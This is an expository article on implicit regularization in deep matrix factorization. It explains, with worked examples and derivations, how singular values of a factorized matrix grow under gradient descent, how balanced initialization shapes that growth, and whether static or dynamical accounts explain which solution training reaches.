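# Singular-value trajectories during training as evidence for a dynamical account of implicit regularization

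## What question do singular-value trajectories help to answer?

Implicit regularization, also called implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even though the loss (the measure of error that training lowers) contains no penalty term that favours them. It matters for neural networks because they usually have far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so many different parameter values can fit the examples perfectly.

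One way to study implicit regularization is to train a model that amounts to a single matrix and plot the matrix's singular values against training time. The singular values are the strengths of the simple pieces into which the matrix can be split. Their curves, called singular-value trajectories, often rise one after another. Researchers disagree about how much the curves explain. The route that training takes may determine what the model learns, or the learned solution may have some property, such as being the smallest one that fits the data, that would identify it without any knowledge of the route.

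### Many exact fits, one result

The equation $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ has two unknowns and a whole line of exact solutions, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The same thing happens when a linear model has more unknowns than training examples, because each example supplies only one equation.

Large nonlinear networks have the same freedom on a larger scale. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. Without two common forms of explicit regularization, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and random cropping of the images, the network classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly,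 but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. A network that flexible very probably has settings that fit every true training label but are useless on new images, yet training on the true labels did not end at one of them. Restoring both forms of regularization raised test accuracy only to 89.05%, so explicit regularization cannot account for most of that accuracy.

The solution that training reaches depends on the algorithm. Gradient descent starts from initial parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters $\theta$ obey the differential equation $\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)$ for a loss $L$.

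For the single equation, suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(x_1 + 2x_2 - 5)^2$. Its gradient is $(x_1 + 2x_2 - 5)\cdot(1, 2)$, which is always a multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore stays on the line through the origin in that direction, and the only exact fit on that line is (1, 2). Under gradient flow, the position at time $t$ is $(1 - e^{-5t})\cdot(1, 2)$. By the same reasoning, a start at (4, 0) leads to (4.2, 0.4). In both cases the endpoint is the exact fit nearest to the start. When the start is zero, this is the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm (the ordinary length of a vector). Here (1, 2) has length 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0).

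*Compressive Sensing* (2026), a tutorial on recovering signals from few measurements, proves that for a system $A\theta = y$ with many solutions, gradient flow from $\theta_0$ converges to $A^{\dagger}y + (I - A^{\dagger}A)\theta_0$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. The first term is the exact solution with the smallest norm. The second is the part of $\theta_0$ that has no effect on $A\theta$, so training leaves it unchanged.

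### Matrices with missing entries

Singular values enter with a slightly richer problem, matrix completion. The task is to fill the gaps in a table, such as film ratings by viewers who have each seen only a few of the films. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) treat this as a prediction problem in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. The observed entries are the training data, the hidden entries are the test data, and the average error on the hidden entries measures generalization. Any numbers in the gaps give a perfect training fit. This makes matrix completion a convenient test case, because the set of exact fits is completely known and we only have to explain which one training produces.

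Suppose a 2×2 matrix has 2 in its top right and bottom left corners, 4 in the bottom right, and a hidden entry in the top left. Filling in 4 gives a matrix that splits neatly into two pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix} = 6\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 2\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is its singular value decomposition. Every matrix $W$ has one, $W = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}$, where the $u_r$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_r$, and the strengths $\sigma_r \ge 0$ are the singular values. Here they are 6 and 2. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, so this one has rank 2. Filling in 1 instead makes the second row twice the first, so one piece is enough. The singular values are then 5 and 0, and the rank is 1.

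Completion is possible only because the table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of it. A 100×100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but one of rank 5 has only 975 independent numbers, so a modest sample of entries can in principle determine it. Searching directly for the fit of lowest rank is computationally intractable in general. A standard substitute is to minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which can be done efficiently. *Compressive Sensing* shows that when each random measurement mixes all the entries, nuclear norm minimisation recovers a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix of rank $r$ from a number of measurements proportional to $r(d_1 + d_2)$.

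Rank is of limited use for following a matrix through training, because it counts a singular value of 0.0001 the same as one of 100, and singular values are rarely exactly zero during training. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* proposed a continuous alternative, the exponential of the entropy $-\sum_r p_r \ln p_r$, where $p_r$ is the $r$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. It ignores the matrix's overall size, so a nearly zero matrix can still have a high effective rank.

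| Hidden entry | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Nuclear norm | Euclidean norm of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.83 and 0.83 | 2 | 1.52 | 5.66 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6 and 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 8.00 | 6.32 |

The prediction depends on the rule, because filling in 0 gives the smallest Euclidean norm, while filling in 1 gives the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm.

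Gradient descent applied directly to the four entries, starting from zero, leaves the hidden entry at 0 because the loss does not depend on it, so its gradient is zero. Matrix factorization instead represents the unknown matrix as a product, $W = W_2W_1$, and gradient descent runs on the two factors. The hidden top left entry of $W$ is now the first row of $W_2$ times the first column of $W_1$. The observed top right entry uses the same row and the observed bottom left entry uses the same column, so fitting the observed entries also moves the hidden one.

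With more factors, the model is a deep matrix factorization, $W = W_N W_{N-1}\cdots W_1$, where $N$ is the depth and $W$ is the product matrix. It is also a linear neural network, since each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, point out that such a network can compute nothing that a single matrix could not. If the inner dimensions are large enough, the factors also put no limit on the rank of $W$. Adding layers then doesn't change which matrices fit the data exactly, only how training moves among them. Arora and colleagues nevertheless found that gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero tends to produce product matrices of low rank. Because the model's form does not impose this low rank, factorization is a good setting for studying implicit regularization.

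### Static and dynamical accounts

An explanation of this tendency can be static or dynamical. A static account identifies the learned solution by a property of the solutions that fit the training data, such as their norm, their rank, or how flat the loss is around them. Training ends at the $\theta$ that minimises some function $R(\theta)$ among all those with $L(\theta) = 0$. In a dynamical account, we cannot tell which of these solutions training reaches without following its path from initialization.

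Much of the optimism about static accounts began with linear regression. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe a widespread hope that the minimum-norm result for linear regression would extend to neural networks, given the right norm for each architecture. For matrix factorization, the leading candidate was the nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues argued instead that trajectories are necessary for understanding generalization. Cohen and Razin likewise present their theory of linear networks as a case where analyzing the dynamics succeeds and other approaches fail.

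The disagreement is hard to state precisely because, under gradient flow, the loss and the starting point already determine the entire path, so the path holds no information that those two lack. A static account offers a shortcut. It predicts which fit training will reach by comparing the candidates, without solving the differential equation. Its rule can mention the starting point, since it still does not need the route from there. But the rule must be fixed before the run. Otherwise "the fit closest to wherever training stopped" would always succeed and explain nothing. *Compressive Sensing* allows $R$ to depend on the initialization and the step size, but even so does not expect a simple rule of this kind to exist in every case.

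Arguments from singular-value trajectories tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Singular values grow in an order set by training.
2. That order decides which of the many fitting solutions training reaches.
3. No property of the final solution alone predicts which one it reaches.

A plot of the singular-value trajectories can support claim 1. Testing claim 2 requires changing the order while keeping the set of fits the same, then checking whether the endpoint moves. Claim 3 is a negative statement about every possible static rule, so supporting it requires counterexamples or a proof. Without claim 3, the account is not fully dynamical.

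### Why a path is not enough

The endpoint of training can sometimes be predicted without knowing the path. For the equation $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, gradient descent starting at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that whenever gradient descent reaches an exact fit in linear regression, it is the exact fit nearest the starting point, whatever the step size and whether each step uses all the examples or a random few. The same holds from a zero start with momentum, a common variant that carries over part of the previous step.

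Even a clear order of learning need not affect which solution training reaches. For example, the equations $10x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 1$ fix two of three unknowns and leave $x_3$ free. Gradient flow from zero gives $x_1 = 1 - e^{-100t}$ and $x_2 = 1 - e^{-t}$, so $x_1$ is almost fully learned before $x_2$ has changed much. If we rewrite the first equation as $0.1x_1 = 0.1$, the exact fits stay the same, but $x_1$ now follows $1 - e^{-0.01t}$ and is learned second. Both runs converge to (1, 1, 0), the fit of smallest norm, so the order affects the result only if training stops early. The counterpart of claim 1 therefore holds here, while claims 2 and 3 fail.

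Factorization makes order matter more. In the earlier example, $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, we can write each unknown as a product of two parameters that start equal, and run gradient flow on the parameters. Each unknown then grows at a rate proportional to its current size, and $x_2$ grows exponentially at twice the rate of $x_1$ because its coefficient is 2. If both products start at 0.01, $x_1$ has only reached 0.1 by the time $x_2$ reaches 1, and training ends near (0.16, 2.42) instead of (1, 2). If $x_1$ still starts at 0.01 but $x_2$ starts at 0.00000001, $x_1$ grows large first, and training ends near (4.995, 0.0025). The equation and its exact fits are the same in both cases, so the order of growth selects the solution in this model, as in claim 2.

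Claim 3 still fails. *Compressive Sensing* sets out the theory of these models, which it calls diagonal linear networks. As a common starting size shrinks towards zero, the endpoint approaches the nonnegative fit with the smallest sum of entries, here (0, 2.5). For any positive starting products $x_i(0)$, the endpoint is exactly the nonnegative fit $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left[ z_i \ln\frac{z_i}{x_i(0)} - z_i + x_i(0) \right],$$

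a kind of distance from the start. This formula covers both runs above, including the one with the head start. The unequal growth explains why the winner wins, and a static rule still names it in advance.

That rule depends on the steps being infinitely small. Gunasekar and colleagues studied a version of natural gradient descent, an optimizer that rescales each step according to the current position. Their version multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's current value, and in the limit of tiny steps it follows the same path as the two-factor model. They ran it on a single example with the same coefficients, $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$, starting from (1, 1), and different finite step sizes led to different exact fits. The runs shared the same data, set of exact fits and starting point, so no rule based on these alone can be right for all of them, which is the kind of evidence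 a dynamical account needs.

A diagonal network is easy to analyse because its components can only grow or shrink. In a general matrix factorization, the singular vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$ also rotate during training, which makes it much harder to tell whether any comparable rule exists.

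## How do singular values move under gradient descent?

In a matrix factorization, how fast a singular value changes depends on its current size. This is because gradient descent adjusts the layers rather than the product matrix directly, and each layer's effect on the product depends on how large the other layers are.

In the simplest case, all $N$ layers are the same single number $w$, so $\sigma = w^N$. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma$. By the chain rule, each layer changes at rate $-w^{N-1}g$, and a small change in one layer changes $\sigma$ by $w^{N-1}$ times as much. Adding up the $N$ layers gives $\dot\sigma = -N w^{2N-2} g = -N\sigma^{2-2/N} g$. The same formula holds for every singular value of a matrix factorization, provided the layers start suitably matched to one another.

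### From the layers to the product matrix

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived an equation for the whole product matrix $W = W_N\cdots W_1$. Let $G = \nabla\ell(W)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the entries of $W$. In matrix completion with squared error, $G$ contains the current error at each observed entry and 0 at each hidden one. Under gradient flow, layer $j$ obeys

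$$\dot W_j = -(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^{\top}\, G\, (W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^{\top},$$

where an empty product counts as the identity matrix. At depth 2 this is just $\dot W_1 = -W_2^{\top}G$ and $\dot W_2 = -GW_1^{\top}$.

Now multiply the equation for layer $j+1$ by $W_{j+1}^{\top}$ on the left, and the equation for layer $j$ by $W_j^{\top}$ on the right. The two right-hand sides become identical, so $W_{j+1}^{\top}\dot W_{j+1} = \dot W_jW_j^{\top}$. Adding each side to its own transpose gives

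$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1}\right) = \frac{d}{dt}\left(W_jW_j^{\top}\right).$$

The difference between $W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1}$ and $W_jW_j^{\top}$ therefore never changes. If it starts at zero for every pair of neighbouring layers, which is called balanced initialization, it stays zero throughout training.

When the layers are balanced, $W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1} = W_jW_j^{\top}$. The eigenvalues of $W_jW_j^{\top}$ are the squared singular values of layer $j$, and its eigenvectors are that layer's left singular vectors. Likewise, $W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1}$ gives the squared singular values and right singular vectors of layer $j+1$. Balance therefore means that all layers have the same nonzero singular values, and that the left singular vectors of each layer match the right singular vectors of the next. The inner vectors then cancel in the product, so each $\sigma_r$ is the $N$-th power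 of the corresponding singular value shared by the layers. Matching vectors without balance would not be enough, because *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) shows that gradient flow does not in general preserve the match.

By the product rule, $\dot W$ is the sum over $j$ of $(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})\,\dot W_j\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)$. Substituting the layer equation puts each partial product next to its own transpose, and balance turns these pairs into fractional powers of $WW^{\top}$ and $W^{\top}W$:

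$$\dot W = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(WW^{\top}\right)^{\frac{N-j}{N}} G \left(W^{\top}W\right)^{\frac{j-1}{N}}.$$

A fractional power keeps a matrix's eigenvectors and raises its eigenvalues to that power. The equation still depends on the depth, but no longer on the individual layers or their widths.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan checked the equation on a regression task with 2,565 gas-sensor readings. They trained linear networks of depth 2 and 3 from small random weights, and trained a single-layer model with the matching update rule. The loss curves agreed closely, and changing the hidden layers from 1 unit to 100 made little difference. But because these networks had a single output, $W$ had only one nonzero singular value, so the test could not show the order in which singular values grow.

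We can apply the equation to the 2×2 completion problem from the previous section, where the observed entries are 2, 2 and 4 and the top left entry is hidden. If two layers each start at 0.1 times the identity, $W$ starts at 0.01 times the identity and stays symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The equation then reduces to $\dot W = -(WG + GW)$, the form that Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) use in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. The hidden entry changes at the rate $2(2 - W_{12})W_{12}$, where $W_{12}$ is the observed top right entry, so it starts to grow as soon as $W_{12}$ rises above zero.

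Arora, Cohen and Hazan show that, for single-output networks with three or more layers, the product-matrix equation cannot be ordinary gradient descent on the loss plus some hidden penalty, as long as the loss gradient is continuous near $W = 0$ and nonzero there. They construct a closed loop around which the velocity field has a nonzero line integral, which is impossible for the gradient of any function. This excludes a penalty that acts at every moment of training, but a rule that predicts only the endpoint could still exist, so claim 3 does not follow.

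### One equation for each singular value

Arora and colleagues write the product matrix as $W(t) = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}$, where the singular values $\sigma_r$ and singular vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$ all change smoothly. This is possible whenever the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, as squared error does. Differentiating $W(t)$ and multiplying by $u_r^{\top}$ on the left and $v_r$ on the right gives $\dot\sigma_r = u_r^{\top}\dot W v_r$. The terms that come from rotation of the singular vectors vanish because the derivative of a fixed-length vector is perpendicular to the vector.

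Substitute the product-matrix equation for $\dot W$. Since $u_r$ and $v_r$ are eigenvectors of the fractional powers, the $j$-th term contributes $(\sigma_r^2)^{(N-j)/N}(\sigma_r^2)^{(j-1)/N}\,u_r^{\top}Gv_r$. The two exponents add up to $1 - 1/N$ for every $j$, so the sum consists of $N$ equal terms:

$$\dot\sigma_r = -N\left(\sigma_r^2\right)^{1-1/N}\left\langle \nabla\ell(W),\, u_rv_r^{\top}\right\rangle.$$

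The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add", so the last factor equals $u_r^{\top}Gv_r$. This gradient component measures how fast the loss would rise if $\sigma_r$ grew while its vectors stayed fixed. Because of the minus sign, $\sigma_r$ grows when that would lower the loss. The middle factor, $(\sigma_r^2)^{1-1/N} = \sigma_r^{2-2/N}$, makes the speed depend on the current size of $\sigma_r$. The table gives the resulting speeds for a gradient component of −1.

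| Depth | Size factor | Speed of a singular value of 1 | Speed of a singular value of 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $\sigma$ | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 3 | $\sigma^{4/3}$ | 3 | 0.0065 | about 464 |
| 4 | $\sigma^{3/2}$ | 4 | 0.004 | 1,000 |

The gap widens mostly because the small value slows down. At depth 4 it moves 250 times more slowly than it would without factorization, while the large value moves only 4 times faster. At depth 2, a singular value with a constant gradient component grows exponentially, at a percentage rate that does not depend on its size. From depth 3 on, that rate increases with size.

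The equation is only part of the argument for claim 1, that singular values grow in an order set by training. It compares two singular values that have the same gradient component, but in a real run the components differ and change. The order also depends on the singular values' starting sizes. Wendin and Altafini give a balanced example with a fully observed target, where the equation has an exact solution. When the singular values start at different sizes, the one with the larger target need not be learned first.

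### How the singular vectors turn

The gradient component also depends on the directions $u_r$ and $v_r$, which move as well. Write $g_{rs} = u_r^{\top}Gv_s$. The entries with $r = s$ change the singular values, and those with $r \ne s$ turn the vectors. For a square matrix with distinct, nonzero singular values, the equations of Arora and colleagues give the speed at which $u_s$ and $v_s$ turn towards $u_r$ and $v_r$:

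$$u_r^{\top}\dot u_s = \frac{\sigma_s g_{rs} + \sigma_r g_{sr}}{\sigma_r^{2/N} - \sigma_s^{2/N}}, \qquad v_r^{\top}\dot v_s = \frac{\sigma_r g_{rs} + \sigma_s g_{sr}}{\sigma_r^{2/N} - \sigma_s^{2/N}}.$$

The denominators are small when two singular values are close, so their vectors can swing round quickly.

If no vector is turning, both numerators must be zero. That gives two linear equations in $g_{rs}$ and $g_{sr}$, and since $\sigma_r \ne \sigma_s$, their only solution is $g_{rs} = g_{sr} = 0$. So the singular vectors of $W$ can be stationary only when they are also singular vectors of the gradient. Earlier work had shown the converse, that aligned vectors do not turn. Neither result guarantees that training will align the vectors.

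In practice, the matrix of entries $g_{rs}$ seems to be close to diagonal. Arora and colleagues tracked these entries as they trained depth-2 factorizations to complete a synthetic matrix and a table of film ratings. While the product matrix was still changing, the entries with $r = s$ were on average much larger than the rest.

The gradient is itself a moving target. At the start of the 2×2 example, $-G$ is close to

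$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 4.83 and −0.83. Every direction is a singular direction of 0.01 times the identity, so the vectors can line up with the gradient immediately. One singular value then grows along the direction (1, 2.41) at a speed of about 0.1, and the other shrinks at about 0.017. But the rank-1 completion has its leading vector along (1, 2). A run that ends there has to turn its leading vector by about 4 degrees on the way.

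If every entry were observed, the gradient of the squared error would be $W - M$ for a target $M$, and singular vectors of $W$ aligned with those of $M$ would stay aligned. In matrix completion, the gradient is zero at the hidden entries, so its singular vectors generally shift as $W$ fits the observed entries.

### A single measurement

When the singular vectors are fixed, we can calculate exactly how far one singular value lags behind another. Arora and colleagues consider a loss with one measurement, $\ell(W) = \frac12(\langle A, W\rangle - y)^2$, for a known square matrix $A$ and a number $y$. The gradient is $\delta A$, where $\delta = \langle A, W\rangle - y$ is the current error. They assume that the singular vectors stay fixed after some time, so each gradient component is then $\delta$ times a singular value $\rho_r$ of $A$, up to sign.

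Dividing the equation for $\sigma_1$ by the one for $\sigma_2$ cancels both the error and the time:

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{d\sigma_2} = \alpha\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right)^{2-2/N}, \qquad \alpha = \pm\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}.$$

At depth 1 the solution is a straight line, $\sigma_1 = \alpha\sigma_2 + c$. At depth 2 it is a power law, $\sigma_1 = c\,\sigma_2^{\alpha}$. At depth 3 or more it is $\sigma_1^{-(N-2)/N} = \alpha\,\sigma_2^{-(N-2)/N} + c$. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and the two singular values start equal, $c$ is positive in the last formula, so $\sigma_1$ stays below a fixed bound however large $\sigma_2$ becomes.

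The equation $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ from the previous section is an example. Let $A$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, let $y = 5$, and start the product matrix at 0.01 times the identity. The product matrix stays diagonal, its singular vectors stay fixed, and $\alpha = \frac12$. The rows below differ only in depth.

| Depth | $x_1$ when $x_2$ reaches 1 | Ceiling on $x_1$ | Exact fit reached |
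|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | none | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 2 | 0.100 | none | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.08 | (0.051, 2.474) |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.04 | (0.035, 2.482) |

At depth 3 or more, a singular value under a constant gradient would grow to infinity in a finite time. The slower-growing singular value has a ceiling because it is still small when the faster one diverges.

All four runs have the same starting product matrix and the same set of possible exact fits, yet they end at different fits. So the way a singular value's growth rate depends on its size helps select the solution, which is consistent with claim 2. The runs don't support claim 3, because we knew each curve before the run began, and its intersection with $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ gives the endpoint without following the training over time. This shortcut requires the singular vectors to stay fixed, and in the general case the example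 takes their final directions as given.

### Why a singular value cannot cross zero

At depth 1 a singular value can pass through zero and change sign. (A negative value here just means that one of its vectors has flipped.) With balanced layers at depth 2 or more, it cannot. Write $g(t)$ for the gradient component of $\sigma_r$. At depth 2 the equation gives

$$\sigma_r(t) = \sigma_r(0)\exp\left(-2\int_0^t g(t')\,dt'\right),$$

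and an exponential is never zero. At depth 3 or more,

$$\sigma_r(t)^{-(N-2)/N} = \sigma_r(0)^{-(N-2)/N} + (N-2)\int_0^t g(t')\,dt'.$$

For $\sigma_r$ to reach zero, the left side would have to become infinite, which cannot happen in finite time while the gradient stays finite.

So the rank of the product matrix never changes during training, and in a run that starts at full rank, "low rank" can only mean that some singular values are very small. The determinant of a square matrix equals the product of its singular values up to sign, so in such a run it never reaches zero and keeps its initial sign. In the 2×2 example, an exact fit with hidden entry $x$ has determinant $4x - 4$, so a run that starts with a positive determinant cannot lead to a fit with $x$ below 1.

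The same barrier can prevent training from fitting the data at all. If two layers each hold the number 0.1 and the target for their product is −1, the product starts at 0.01, falls towards zero and never becomes negative. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove more generally that for every even depth, with all layers the same size, there are targets that gradient descent fails to fit from some balanced starts, whatever the step size.

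### When the layers are only roughly balanced

Starting every layer at the same multiple of the identity gives exact balance, but independent random weights do not. If the two layers start at 1 and 0.01 instead of 0.1 and 0.1, their product is still 0.01, but gradient descent can now reach the target of −1, because the second number can pass through zero while the first stays close to 1.

The speed also changes when layers share singular vectors but not singular values. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) derives the layer gradients for this case. They imply that if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two layers' values for one component, the product $\sigma = a_1a_2$ moves at $-(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$ times its gradient component. When both values are 0.1, the multiplier is 0.02, as in the balanced equation. When they are 1 and 0.01, the product is still 0.01 but the multiplier is about 1, so the product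 moves 50 times faster and its small size slows it almost not at all. Since $a_1^2 + a_2^2$ is never less than $2a_1a_2$, a product of a given size moves slowest when the layers are balanced.

The product matrix alone therefore no longer determines its own motion. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) derives equations for unbalanced starts that include both the initial imbalance and the product matrix. Setting the imbalance to zero recovers the equation of Arora, Cohen and Hazan.

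Small random weights fall between these extremes. Arora, Golowich and colleagues call layers $\delta$-balanced if the Frobenius norm of $W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1} - W_jW_j^{\top}$ is at most $\delta$ for every pair of neighbouring layers. They show that Gaussian weights with standard deviation $s$ are $\delta$-balanced with probability at least $1 - 10Ns^4d^3/\delta^2$, where $d$ is the largest layer dimension. For three 100×100 layers with $s = 0.001$, the weights are 0.05-balanced with probability at least 98.8%.

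Whether an imbalance of 0.05 is small depends on the stage of training. Wendin and Altafini show that $\delta$-balance forces the squared singular values of neighbouring layers to agree to within $\delta$. It also nearly aligns the singular vectors whose singular values are large and well separated compared with $\delta$. Once a singular value of the product has grown to about 1, this imbalance hardly matters. At the start, however, the squared singular values of the layers are far below 0.05, so the bound places no useful limit on how much they differ. Independent random layers are badly mismatched relative to their own size. Gradient flow keeps the absolute mismatch constant, so the relative mismatch shrinks only because the weights grow. The singular-value equation is thus least reliable in the first moments of training, when some singular values may gain a head start.

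Finite gradient steps can reduce the imbalance between layers. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the gap $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by exactly $1 - \eta^2g^2$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $w_1w_2$. Moderate steps therefore shrink the gap. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that the layers' singular values also become increasingly balanced in deeper factorizations if the starting scale is below a certain threshold.

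Arora, Golowich and colleagues prove that with sufficiently small steps the imbalance never exceeds $2\delta$. Their theorem applies to fully observed targets and requires the product matrix to start closer to the target than any lower-rank matrix is. Only one product matrix fits the data in that setting, so although the theorem supports the approximation, it does not show which solution training reaches when many fit. For matrix completion, where many matrices fit the data, Razin and Cohen extend their own results to approximately balanced initializations.

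The case for balance is weaker outside linear networks with small initial weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect standard networks to satisfy the balance condition under the initializations used in practice.

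## Why do singular values rise one after another?

In a factorized matrix, a small singular value grows at a rate that increases with its target. If all the singular values start tiny, the one with the largest target can finish growing before the next becomes noticeable. This is easiest to see when training uses every entry of a target matrix $M$ and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, because the singular-value equation then has an exact solution.

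### Three targets, solved exactly

Take a symmetric target with positive eigenvalues $\mu_1 > \mu_2 > \dots$ and a depth-2 factorization whose product matrix starts at $\alpha$ times the identity. The singular vectors of $W$ then match those of $M$ throughout, so the gradient component of $\sigma_i$ is just its remaining error, $\sigma_i - \mu_i$, and the equation becomes

$$\dot\sigma_i = 2\sigma_i(\mu_i - \sigma_i).$$

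Each singular value evolves independently of the others. While $\sigma_i$ is small, the bracket is close to $\mu_i$, so $\sigma_i$ grows like $\alpha e^{2\mu_i t}$. Growth stops as $\sigma_i$ approaches $\mu_i$. The full solution, which Li and colleagues write out, is an S-shaped curve:

$$\sigma_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i}{1 + \left(\mu_i/\alpha - 1\right)e^{-2\mu_i t}}.$$

Each singular value reaches half its target $\mu_i$ at time $\ln\left((\mu_i - \alpha)/\alpha\right)/(2\mu_i)$. For small $\alpha$ this is roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$, so doubling the target about halves the time. The table gives these times for targets 4, 2 and 1, with the period in which each singular value rises from 10% to 90% of its target in brackets.

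| Starting size $\alpha$ | Target 4 | Target 2 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.90 (1.63 to 2.17) | 3.63 (3.08 to 4.18) | 6.91 (5.81 to 8.01) |
| 0.1 | 0.46 (0.18 to 0.73) | 0.74 (0.19 to 1.29) | 1.10 (0 to 2.20) |

With the tiny initialization, the singular values rise one at a time. At time 2.6 they are 3.99, 0.03 and 0.0002, and at time 5 they are 4.00, 1.99 and 0.02. With the larger initialization, when the first singular value reaches 90% of its final value, the second is halfway to its own and the third is about a third of the way.

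Each singular value takes about $2.2/\mu_i$ to climb from 10% to 90% of its target, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Shrinking $\alpha$ lengthens only the wait before the climb, and lengthens it most for the smallest targets, so the singular values rise at more widely separated times.

At depth 1, the singular values rise together. The equation is $\dot\sigma_i = \mu_i - \sigma_i$, so from a zero start every singular value reaches half its target at time 0.69. A model without factorization can still learn in order if some inputs are larger than others, as in the earlier example with $10x_1 = 10$, but that order doesn't depend on the size of the target.

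The order also depends on the singular values starting at equal sizes. If the singular value with target 1 starts at 0.01 and the other two start at 0.000001, it reaches half-height at time 2.30, before the one with target 2 does at 3.63. Dividing all three starting sizes by 1,000 restores the original order, with half-heights at 5.35 for target 2 and 5.76 for target 1. A larger starting size adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of a singular value, and that amount matters less as all the starting sizes shrink together.

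### How depth changes the wait

For depth $N$ the equation is $\dot\sigma = N\sigma^{2-2/N}(\mu - \sigma)$. While $\sigma$ is much smaller than $\mu$, we can replace the bracket by $\mu$ and integrate. For $N \ge 3$ this gives

$$t \approx \frac{\alpha^{-(1-2/N)} - \sigma^{-(1-2/N)}}{(N-2)\,\mu}.$$

Once $\sigma$ is well above $\alpha$, the second term in the numerator is negligible, and the wait is about $\alpha^{-(1-2/N)}/((N-2)\mu)$. It therefore grows as a power of $1/\alpha$, rather than logarithmically as at depth 2. The wait is about $\alpha^{-1/3}/\mu$ at depth 3 and $\alpha^{-1/2}/(2\mu)$ at depth 4.

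Dividing $\alpha$ by 1,000 therefore adds about $3.5/\mu$ to the wait at depth 2, but multiplies the wait by 10 at depth 3. The climb from 10% to 90% still doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so at depth 3 the gaps outgrow the climbs much sooner. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the climbs fall in these periods:

| Depth | Target 4 | Target 2 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 |
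| 3 | 2.18 to 2.49 | 4.19 to 4.99 | 7.95 to 9.96 |

At depth 2, each singular value starts to rise at about the time the previous one levels off, while at depth 3 there are clear plateaus between the rises. Training also takes longer at depth 3. From $\alpha = 0.000001$, the depth-3 singular values reach half-height at times 24.9, 49.7 and 99.1.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, call the learning of two singular values incremental if the larger one gets most of the way to its target before the smaller one has covered more than a small fraction of the distance to its own. They prove a bound on the largest starting size at which this happens, which depends on the ratio $r$ of the larger target to the smaller. As $r$ approaches 1, the permitted starting size shrinks exponentially in $1/(r-1)$ at depth 2, but only like a power of $r - 1$ at depth 3 or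 more.

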